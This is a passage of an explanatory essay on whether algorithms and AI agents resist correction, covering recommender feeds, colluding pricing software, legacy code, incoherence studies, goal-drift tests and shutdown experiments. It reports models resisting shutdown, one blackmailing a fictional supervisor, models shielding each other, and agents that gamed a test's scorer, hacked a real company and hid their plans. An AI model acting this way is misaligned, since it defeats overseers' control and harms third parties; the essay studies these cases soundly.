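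This shows that the feed changed people, but not that the software chose posts in order to change them. The effect could have been the same if conservative posts simply got more reactions in 2023. A recommender would show evidence of an incentive to change users if it passed over the clip that would do best today and picked one that would make the user easier to retain later. Some deployed software could have learned to do this. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube recommender that is rewarded in training partly for what users watch after a recommendation. At least one real product could therefore increase its reward by changing users' tastes, but no public study has shown that it does.

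### Pricing software that retaliates

Pricing programs can learn to retaliate when rivals cut prices, even if nobody programs them to. Suppose two shops each earn $10 a day while both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $15 that day. If the other then cuts its price too, and both earn $4 a day for the next three days, the first shop makes $27 over the four days instead of $40. The prospect of retaliation gives both shops a reason to keep prices high.

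*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports this pattern in simulations. The pricing programs had data on recent prices but could not communicate, and had no instructions to cooperate. They tried prices at random at first, then gradually shifted to those with the highest estimated long-run profit. Profits typically ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both prices gradually rose again.

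Retaliating against a rival isn't resistance to correction, because the rival has no authority over the program. The software could not resist a regulator's price cap, because all it can do is choose a price. But a regulator could not remove the retaliation itself by deleting a line of code, because it exists only in the values the program has learned.

The simulated programs usually needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. If a program set one price a day, 500,000 rounds would take almost 1,400 years, though a firm could train it in a simulation first. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (2024), Asker, Fershtman and Pakes show that programs compete much harder if they also learn what they would have earned at prices they didn't charge.

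Evidence from real markets is less direct. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) studied German petrol stations, which gained wide access to pricing software in 2017. The researchers had no record of which stations used it, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as a station starting to change its price more often. In places with two stations, profit margins stayed the same if only one seemed to have adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both had. The rise began about a year after both had adopted it, as we would expect if the programs took time to learn.

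High prices can also arise without learned retaliation. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows that prices rise if one shop's software can respond to a rival faster than the rival can change its own price. The slower shop has little reason to set a low price, because the faster one would immediately undercut it. The petrol stations' managers may also have set the software to match the price at the station across the road.

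### Code that is hard to change

Software can be very hard to correct even when it has no way of opposing an engineer. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) describe a problem they observed at Google, which they call "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model mixes its inputs together, so changing one alters how much the others affect the output. Other teams may also use that output without telling the people who maintain the model, and their products may break when the output changes.

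X's formula could have this problem. The weight on reports is so large partly because reports are rare. If a designer made the report button easier to find and reports became ten times as common, the model would learn to predict more of them. The insult that lost 0.05 for its 1 in 5,000 chance of a report would then lose about 0.47, more than its whole score, although nobody had changed the ranking code. Engineers who know this may put off even a harmless change until they have tested it.

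Old government systems are even harder to change. *Agencies Need to Develop Modernization Plans for Critical Legacy Systems*, a 2019 report by the US Government Accountability Office, identified the ten critical federal systems most in need of modernisation, which were between 8 and 51 years old. State systems have similar problems. When Congress increased unemployment benefits in March 2020, some legislators wanted to replace each worker's lost wages in full. Officials warned that many states' computers couldn't calculate this, so Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefits, which left many people with more than they had earned at work. This is a clear case of inertia, because the old code didn't protect any particular level of benefits and would have obstructed a complicated cut just as much.

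Programmers often deliberately make smart contracts impossible to change. These are programs that run on a blockchain, a record shared by many computers. In June 2016 an attacker drained about $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund built from smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, by exploiting a mistake in its code. The developers could see what was happening but couldn't correct the code. The following month, most of Ethereum's users adopted a new version of the blockchain that returned the money to investors. A minority refused and still maintain the old version.

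In 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that hides where payments come from. Its website went offline, but the contracts kept working for anyone who used them directly. The contracts have no goal and did nothing to oppose the sanctions, but their developers may well have intended them to be hard to stop, since making a program uneditable protects it from courts and governments as well as thieves. Software can therefore be hard to change because its developers wanted to prevent correction.

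### Buttons with little effect

A feed's controls often do little for users who try to correct it. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) reports on a study of YouTube's controls by the Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns for a more open internet. Nearly 23,000 volunteers installed a browser extension, and the researchers measured how often YouTube kept recommending videos similar to ones the volunteers had rejected. The most effective control, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations. Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "dislike" 12% and "not interested" 11%. YouTube replied that its controls don't block whole topics because doing so could create echo chambers.

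Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that YouTube's recommendations adapted to new viewing habits within about 30 videos, so general inertia is a poor explanation for why the buttons for rejecting videos have little effect. YouTube may limit their effect because people would otherwise watch less. But someone who rejects a cookery video may dislike the presenter and still want recipes, so it may also be right not to infer too much from one click. YouTube could test this by giving the buttons a much stronger effect for some users and measuring their viewing and satisfaction. If satisfaction rose while viewing fell, YouTube's decision whether to keep the stronger buttons would show which it valued more.

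### When re-ranking works

Changing the order of a feed can alter how users feel about political opponents within days. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on X, run without the company's help during the 2024 US election campaign. 1,256 volunteers used a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they loaded. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and the extension moved them down for some people and up for others. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The effect is small, but the researchers compare it to roughly three years of ordinary change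 in American attitudes.

X has made a similar correction itself. In July 2026 it began to favour posts from mutual follows, the people a user follows who also follow that user. Nikita Bier, then its head of product, said the company had noticed that "this data was missing from the algo", according to Social Media Today. For original posts by mutual follows, the published code raises the reply weight from the usual 5 to 20. If the dog photo came from a mutual follow, its score would rise from 0.20 to 0.35, while the insult from a stranger would stay at 0.17.

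Bier later told critics that angry replies had been causing people to see more ragebait, and that the change had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He described the change as a "15x boost", although going from 5 to 20 is only a fourfold increase. No independent study has confirmed the reduction in ragebait, and in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, the reporter says his own feed suggests otherwise. One user's count in *Twitter Thoughts For You* offers some evidence that the mix of accounts changed. Posts from people he followed rose from 27% to 37% of the first 300 items in his feed.

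If a company edits its weights every few weeks but leaves a harmful one alone for years, old code can't be the reason for the delay. For example, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports from internal documents that Facebook began counting an "angry" reaction as five likes in 2017. Staff soon warned that this could promote harmful content, but Facebook didn't reduce the weight to zero until 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and violent content, and their overall activity didn't fall.

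The delay looks goal-driven if managers expected the change to reduce engagement, and more like neglect if they hadn't thought about it. X's change is ambiguous too, because favouring friends' posts may have increased engagement as well as reducing ragebait. If so, it doesn't show that X would give up engagement for its users' sake.

The ranking software did nothing to prevent these corrections, but later tests could undo them. If X still chose versions by how many replies they produced, a later test could favour a smaller bonus for friends or a larger weight for everyone else, and bring the insults back. A browser extension like the one Piccardi and colleagues used is not subject to those tests, but it works only while X's website lets it read and reorder the posts.

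## Whether more capable systems are more coherent

If systems become more coherent as they become more capable, they may also become harder to correct. A ranking formula cannot oppose the engineer who edits it, but a more capable system might find a way to, and it would do so more reliably if it were coherent, meaning that all its choices served one goal.

One reason to think more capable systems are more coherent is that incoherence is wasteful, as it was for the retailer that paid three fees to end up with its original supplier. AI Impacts gives the example of a company that goes through three chief executives with different priorities, so it tries to expand into textiles and then to cut everything outside its central business. Much of the executives' work cancels out, even if they never plot against each other. A rival that stuck to either plan would get further on the same budget, so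 competition should favour firms whose decisions fit together.

A cleverer system should also find it easier to notice such waste. But AI Impacts points out that the system will correct it only if the likely loss is large enough to deserve attention, the system can change its own preferences, and it sees the loss as a reason to change them. The last condition fails if the retailer's managers think the three fees are worth paying. Competition may not force a firm to change either because, as Alchian argued, a wasteful firm can survive as long as it makes some profit.

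A system that tries to make its preferences consistent may fail. Grace imagines an entity that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below them, so it decides to value them equally.

This leaves the circle intact. Suppose the entity pays a cent to trade its fruit for one it prefers, and swaps for free between fruits it likes equally. A trader can sell it a pear for its apple, swap the pear for an orange and the orange for a banana, and then sell it back the apple. Each round cost the entity three cents before the repair and costs two now, but the trader can still repeat it indefinitely. Ranking pears above oranges would have removed the circle, but the repair compromised by treating them as equal. A board that settles every dispute between two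 departments by compromise could make the same mistake.

Grace guesses that repairs like this are rarer than ones that help, but says she doesn't know. AI Impacts expects most repairs to leave a system's goals much the same, with less conflict between them. For example, someone who has been willing to trade a red ball for anything from ten to fifteen blue ones might settle on twelve.

Greater capability can also give a system more comparisons to keep consistent. Four fruits make six pairs to compare, but a retailer with 100 products has 4,950. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect some pressure towards coherence, but doesn't show that this pressure will be enough to make more capable systems more coherent.

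### A survey of animals, people, organisations and AI models

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent. He tested the idea by asking 14 scientists for their opinions. Four of them listed machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organisations, for a total of 60 entities. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell any of them his hypothesis, and he shuffled the list for each rater.

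The rankings fitted the hypothesis. Within each category, the more intelligent one group considered an entity, the less coherent the other group generally considered it. The raters thought machine-learning models much less coherent than living creatures of the same intelligence. Comparisons between categories are less reliable, though, because at least one rater didn't know how to compare organisations with individual humans and so ranked every organisation as more intelligent.

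Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot. It collected the opinions of a few people with similar backgrounds, all of whom knew him. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because they understood the question differently. They had to judge how well an entity's behaviour fits a single fixed utility function, how well it fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself.

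An entity can lack a single simple goal without undermining itself, as one commenter argues in the discussion under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique of later research by Sohl-Dickstein and others. A thermostat easily fits a single utility function because it has only one simple goal. A woman who runs a business, raises children and plays chess fits one less neatly, but her projects may not conflict. Someone who keeps making and breaking the same resolution, however, is undermining himself. If the raters were thinking mainly of simplicity, the survey shows that clever entities do more kinds of things, which is not surprising.

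The raters may also have mistaken plans they didn't understand for a lack of plans. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones but look less so because people understand fewer of a crow's actions. Choosing famous organisations could have created part of the pattern too. A company can become well known through brilliant staff or unusual discipline, but rarely does so without either. Among well-known companies, the less brilliant ones therefore tend to be disciplined, even if the two qualities are unrelated among companies in general.

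A better test would use measurements instead of opinions. For organisations, Sohl-Dickstein suggests estimating how much of a scarce resource, such as staff time or money, is spent on activities not directly linked to the organisation's mission. If 30 of a retailer's 200 staff work on a film studio, its incoherence by this measure is 15%. Applying the measure requires judgement, for example about whether a charity's fundraising counts as part of its mission. He also asks whether organisations that have survived longer are more coherent than others of similar intelligence. A positive result would suggest that competition selects for coherence, though long survival can also be due to luck.

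### Splitting errors into bias and variance

AI models are easier to measure because researchers can give them the same task many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this and divided each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers are right on average but differ between attempts.

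For example, suppose three models each make four attempts to forecast how many lamps a shop will sell, and the right answer is 100.

| Model | Forecasts | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110, 110, 110, 110 | 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 90, 110, 90, 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| C | 100, 120, 100, 120 | 110 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |

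Models A and B are equally inaccurate, but only A's error is predictable. A shop that knew about it could correct it by subtracting 10 from every forecast. Averaging a model's forecasts would remove all of B's error but only half of C's.

The researchers apply the same idea to programming, where code either passes a test or fails it. If a model's code passes one test in 24 of 30 attempts, the error is 0.2, of which 0.04 is bias² and 0.16 is variance. Error-incoherence is therefore 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8, the same as the pass rate. This is true of any single test, because at a pass rate of p the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p). A model that improves from passing 50% of the time to passing 80% of the time therefore becomes more incoherent on that test by this measure. Over many tests, the score depends on how the failures are spread, so a model that always passes the easy tests and always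 fails the hard ones scores 0.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family of models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), and real software problems (SWE-bench). They also asked the models safety questions, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objectives. They normally collected at least 30 attempts at each question.

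The clearest finding is that models' errors vary more when they reason for longer or take more actions. This held for every task and every leading model measured. Models may think longer about harder questions, which could partly explain the result, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, separating those with more reasoning than the median from those with less. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although both groups were about equally accurate.

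This comparison controls for difficulty, but it doesn't prove that long reasoning makes a model erratic. Some questions may have only one answer that a short argument can support, but several that a longer argument can make look plausible. Short attempts at those questions would agree more often than long ones, whichever model was answering.

Raising a model's reasoning budget, a setting that controls how much it thinks, had a different effect from letting it ramble. Accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts helped much more. In theory, averaging n independent attempts divides the variance by n and leaves the bias unchanged, and o4-mini's results fit this. Averaging four independent forecasts from model C would reduce its variance from 100 to 25 and its error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. Averaging works for forecasts,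 but it can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every difficulty level, and their errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers call this trend noisy. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that in Google's Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group.

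The strongest evidence that larger models are less coherent comes from an artificial task. Researchers trained small neural networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that finds the minimum of a mathematical function step by step. They then ran each network on its own from 4,096 starting points. Larger networks finished closer to the minimum, and their bias shrank much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

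According to the critique, this bias came from a lack of skill. A small network that stops halfway down the valley isn't aiming for a different destination, so its consistent error is a poor model of an AI system that competently pursues the wrong goal.

The main tests used models that were leading in summer 2025, as Hägele and colleagues note in a blog post about the study, and nobody seems to have published the same tests on newer ones. Newer models can complete much longer tasks. METR, which measures the abilities of AI agents, estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an even chance of completing tasks that take skilled people an hour, and that the newer Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that take them more than five hours. METR later cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

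An agent that keeps losing track of its task is unlikely to finish five hours of work, so newer models must be better at keeping their actions coherent over time. This is compatible with the finding about long reasoning, because a newer model might fail less often at every length of task while its failures still vary more on long tasks than on short ones.

### Objections and a revision

Error-incoherence measures how inconsistent a model's errors are, regardless of their size. Model A counts as perfectly coherent, as would a broken program that gave the same wrong answer to everything. A model that alternated between forecasts of 99 and 101 would have an error of only 1, a hundredth of A's, but an error-incoherence of 1, the maximum. The critique argues that a very capable system could therefore score high and still pursue goals that conflict with people's interests.

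Varied behaviour can also be the best way to pursue a goal. A retailer that inspects its shops for theft should choose which ones to visit at random, so that dishonest staff can't predict an inspection. One commenter on the critique notes that optimal players of many games also randomise, and worries that the measure would count their choices as noise.

Another commenter defends the measure as weak evidence. A capable system with the wrong goal should know the best way to pursue it and act that way nearly every time, so its failures should look alike. It could choose a new goal at random for each attempt, but then it might also change goals partway through an attempt and achieve very little. Varied failures are therefore some evidence against a competent system with a stable wrong goal. The critic replies that a system hiding its goals could look both friendly and incoherent during testing.

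A third commenter calls the finding about long reasoning trivial, because harder tasks lead to more mistakes and mistakes are variance. But harder tasks could have pushed the results in either direction. A model that finds a programming task far too hard may fail the same test in all 30 attempts, which the measure counts entirely as bias.

Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Language models are dynamical systems, meaning their state changes step by step, and almost no possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed objective. The critique quotes a reply from Claude Opus 4.5 that almost none of them write grammatical English either, though language models do. Developers train AI agents specifically to complete long tasks, rather than picking systems at random.

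The study may also treat several kinds of failure as one. A LessWrong post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, says an agent can lose track of important information, never look for it, or understand the situation but have the wrong values. The post proposes testing for the first by repeating the information just before the agent acts. If the error disappears, the agent had probably lost track. The post predicts that losing track will explain most of the variation in long attempts, but nobody has reported running the test.

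One of the study's authors accepted some of the critique in a reply. The author agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name, because it could also mean making few errors, or making related errors within a single attempt, and the study measured neither. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligence.

The researchers then revised the paper and the blog post. In its conference abstract, *The Hot Mess of AI* states that models become more incoherent the longer they reason. The revised version states that their failures become more incoherent, and calls the measure "error-incoherence". In the blog post, the researchers originally claimed that scale doesn't imply "supercoherence", but they now claim only that it doesn't imply more coherent errors.

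The revised abstract still predicts that AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The experiments give this prediction little support because they required tasks with a known right answer. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

### A small Google and a large one

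Another comment on the critique distinguishes two meanings of coherence. The commenter thinks Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is far more capable. In a firm of ten, everybody can know what everybody else is doing and drop a project that doesn't help. In a very large firm, two teams may build competing products, and a third may work on something neither needs.

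The commenter suggests the term "relative coherence" for how well a system's parts work together compared with how well they could after a few small changes. "Absolute coherence" is the ability to combine many parts for some purpose. A student who memorises a theorem without seeing how it relates to the rest of mathematics gains absolute coherence because she can solve more problems, but loses relative coherence because her knowledge is less connected than before.

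Sohl-Dickstein makes a similar point with a rough formula, in which a system's effective capability is its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. Suppose 90% of the work in a ten-person firm serves a common purpose, compared with 30% in a firm of 100,000. The small firm then has the equivalent of 9 people working towards its purpose and the large one has 30,000, so the large firm can do far more despite being less coherent.

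The survey's raters judged something close to internal consistency, and were told to ignore how effectively an entity uses its intelligence. Even if the results are right, they don't show that more intelligent systems are worse at achieving their goals. The tests of whether firms maximise profit have a similar limit, since a firm that forgoes a tenth of its possible profit may still have billions to spend on a goal it pursues.

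To a regulator facing a firm that wants to resist, the firm's capability matters more than its coherence. A retailer whose sales and finance departments keep reversing each other's prices can still hire excellent lawyers to fight an order, and those lawyers only need to work together for the length of the case.

A firm's lack of coherence can also help a regulator, because some people in the firm may want the correction. Volkswagen's concealment of its emissions-cheating software ended soon after one employee disobeyed his supervisors and told California's regulator about it. A firm with the same resources and no such employee would have been harder to correct.

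## How goal-directed AI agents are, and how they respond to correction

A language model takes in text and writes a continuation. A developer turns one into an agent by running it in a loop. Suppose a retailer wants software that restocks its lamps. The developer writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, which state the goal and list commands (tools) for checking stock and placing orders. The model writes a command, an ordinary program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the longer text and writes its next command. The loop continues until the model reports that it is done or somebody stops it.

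The agent's goal could come from the prompt, from training or from both. "Keep at least 50 lamps in stock" comes from the prompt, and the developer can change it by replacing 50 with 60. But developers also train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, so an agent may have tendencies that aren't in any prompt. If the restocking agent refused to buy from a supplier that seemed to use child labour, the refusal would probably come from training.

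A goal that comes only from the prompt should disappear when the prompt changes, while a lasting goal from training should appear under many different prompts and might survive an instruction to drop it. An agent can also act against its developer's wishes by mistake, without pursuing a different goal.

### How much of its ability a model uses

A model that builds a poor tower of blocks may be incapable of building a better one, or it may not be using all of its ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these explanations by first measuring what the model can do. Their score is

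goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, and given how well the model measures blocks, it should reach 17 cm. If it reaches only 16.5 cm, it scores 0.75. A model that measured less accurately and could reach 16.5 cm at best would score 1 for the same tower. The Texas electricity study used a similar scale, but it compared each company with the best possible bid, without allowing for what the company's staff were able to work out.

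The tests used three to five simulated blocks and a measuring tool whose readings were typically off by about 10%. A model could measure a block any number of times, and averaging four readings would halve the error. To find out how well a model could measure, the researchers asked it only for the height of a single block. They then simulated the towers it would have built if it had measured every block that well. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height. Sometimes the software also changed a fifth of the model's moves at random and interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia.

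Most of the eight models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not use their full ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained far below what its abilities allowed.

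The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task. The order was also similar in a test where the tower fell and the model could either rebuild it or give up. So thoroughness may be a lasting property of a model, even though the goal of stacking blocks came from the prompt and presumably ended with the task.

A competing goal could also cause a low score. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would discourage repeated measurement. Their method measures only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt, so it can't detect such a goal directly. The results are out of date, because they come from models available in spring 2025, and newer agents can work on a task for hours. Even Rajcic and Søgaard accept that allowing for ability could in theory solve some of their puzzles, such as a stone that "wants" cheese but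 can't move.

### Looking for the goal inside a model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines both a model's moves and its internal states. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. On 7-by-7 grids, 97% of its moves were optimal, compared with 79% on 15-by-15 grids. All of its moves were optimal on grids without internal walls, but only 67% were in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting the map made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on a habit such as turning right.

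When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. After the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. The researchers suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. This is weak evidence of a lasting goal to collect keys, since the model left the key alone in 83% of attempts. It looks more like a learned association interfering with the assigned task.

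The researchers trained small classifiers to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The reconstruction identified about 75% of squares correctly before the model wrote out its reasoning and 60% afterwards, perhaps because the model's activity had shifted from the layout of the grid to its next move. Even on the largest grids, the goal's reconstructed position was on average less than two squares from the real one.

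58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real map were optimal on the reconstructed one. The model may therefore have been pursuing the goal using an inaccurate map, like the retailer that sets a poor price because it underestimates demand for a lamp. But with only four possible moves, some mistakes would be optimal on a wrong map by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real map slightly better overall, at about 87% compared with 82.5% for the reconstructed map.

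Representing the goal's location also differs from pursuing the goal, since a model that only had to describe the grid would presumably represent that location too. The researchers altered the model's internal activity as if the goal or the agent had moved. This changed the model's choices only when they altered every layer at once, so they could not establish that the representations they had found were causing its moves.

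### Keeping to a goal under pressure

An agent that runs part of a business has to keep to its goal for a long time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for goal drift, a gradual departure from the assigned goal. They put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. Each agent then received emails and news articles that pressured it to pursue the other goal but never ordered it to switch. An agent that put 80% of its budget into shares that fit its assigned goal without this pressure, and 60% with it, had a drift score of 0.2.

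When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to pursue profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. A hidden preference for profit or for the environment can't explain drift in both directions. Training still seems to have played a part, because the emails worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. Telling the agents that they had only one goal and should ignore the other nearly eliminated the drift.

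The agents did worse when they had to pursue profit as a temporary step and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right shares after 64. Agents were generally worse at selling shares they should no longer hold than at buying the right new ones.

The agents seem to have done this because they were continuing whatever pattern was in front of them. Arike and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation. When they replaced an agent's earlier messages with random text, the agent did worse afterwards the more random text there was. They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. A less simple explanation could also be true, that a means had become an end, as with a retailer that comes to pursue market share for its own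 sake.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 rounds of pressure. They were less reliable when they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered off course. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. In the hardest test of this kind, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly but failed to sell the wrong shares, which is an error rather than the pursuit of a goal of their own.

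Menon and colleagues warn that agents which resist drift might also resist correction. In one test, they had agents pursue profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote the system prompt to make cutting emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting was good at switching. The researchers could not tell whether the models that failed to switch had missed the change or had disregarded it because of their earlier behavior.

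GPT-5.1 ignored emails that argued for a different goal but obeyed a new system prompt. This behavior is close to Hudson's definition of a corrigible goal, which allows changes that people request through designated channels. However, the new prompt simply replaced the old one, so the test doesn't show how an agent behaves when it has evidence that somebody is about to change its goal.

The models also differed in whose instructions they followed. When the system prompt set profit as the goal and a user then asked for lower emissions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user. Obeying the latest message makes an agent easy to correct, but also easy for a stranger to redirect.

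### Models that acted against shutdown

Some models resist correction in tests. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses the most comprehensive study, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for another problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

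The instrumental argument predicts this behaviour, because a switched-off model can't finish its task. Thorstad also finds it unsurprising, because the models had been told to complete the task and nothing indicated that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. On this reading, their instructions were ambiguous and the models prioritised the wrong instruction.

If so, clearer instructions should reduce resistance, and they did. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the prompt added that they should do so even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4's rate was still 67%. It fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

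A team at Google DeepMind made the instructions even clearer by telling models how to comply. According to Thorstad, resistance then disappeared in all three models tested (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini), even when the team told the models that a more capable system would replace them. The test did not include Grok 4, which had resisted most persistently. When Gemini failed to comply with earlier versions of the instructions, its written reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown warning was part of the puzzle.

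The DeepMind team also asked the models to shut down after finishing the problems, and the models always complied. Matched comparisons like this can identify goal-driven resistance. The models resisted only when shutdown would interrupt the assigned task, which suggests that they were protecting the task rather than their own survival.

The models' resistance was still goal-driven. The ambiguity explains why they put the task first, but they had a reason to avoid shutdown only because it threatened the task. People disagree about how worrying this is. If one sentence in a prompt can establish whether the task or shutdown takes priority, developers can add it. But that sentence might not stop an agent from protecting its task in another way, such as hiding a mistake from the person who would halt the work, and developers can't list every such possibility in advance.

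Thorstad gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting he has found on a walk but drops it when asked. GPT-5 and o3 likewise complied once their instructions were clear. Thorstad also cautions that Schlatter and colleagues studied a single task in which the models could do no significant harm, and that one of the thirteen models accounts for most of the stubborn resistance.

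The results of other tests are harder to explain as attempts to finish a task. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, Claude 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor who was planning to shut it down. Most of the models Anthropic tested still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and their replacement would have the same priorities. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the fictional company's interests and distrust of the scenario.

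Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating people, who often protect others, or may be generally averse to harming other agents. Either tendency would come from training and could appear under many prompts, as a lasting goal would. But a model that imitates people might blackmail someone in a scenario that reads like a thriller and accept shutdown during ordinary work. To conclude that models have a lasting goal of preserving themselves or each other, researchers would need to find the same behaviour in many unrelated settings, even after clear instructions to allow shutdown.

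### Incidents outside the laboratory

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI invited three investigators working for METR to study what the agents did and why. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a way to cheat within hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept their cheating. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face became part of the agents' research into the scoring system.

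The agents were therefore pursuing a proxy for the assigned task, the score that OpenAI used to test whether they could solve security problems, some of which were impossible. They were strikingly persistent, with about 1,200 working together, but the motive that the investigators found is much closer to excessive zeal for a test than to a wish to escape or survive.

Some agents even accepted failing their own part of the test to benefit the group. An agent that cared only about its own score or survival would have had no reason to do this. The agents may have treated each other's messages much as the models in the investment experiment treated GPT-4o mini's trades, and continued in the direction the group had already taken, but nobody has tested this explanation.

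The agents also tried to keep their plans secret, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. If they did this to keep people from stopping them, it was goal-driven resistance, even though nobody had yet tried to correct them. The incident partly answers Thorstad's complaint that shutdown studies involve no significant harm, because the agents damaged a real company's security. But it didn't test shutdown, and it doesn't show whether the agents would have obeyed a clear order to stop.

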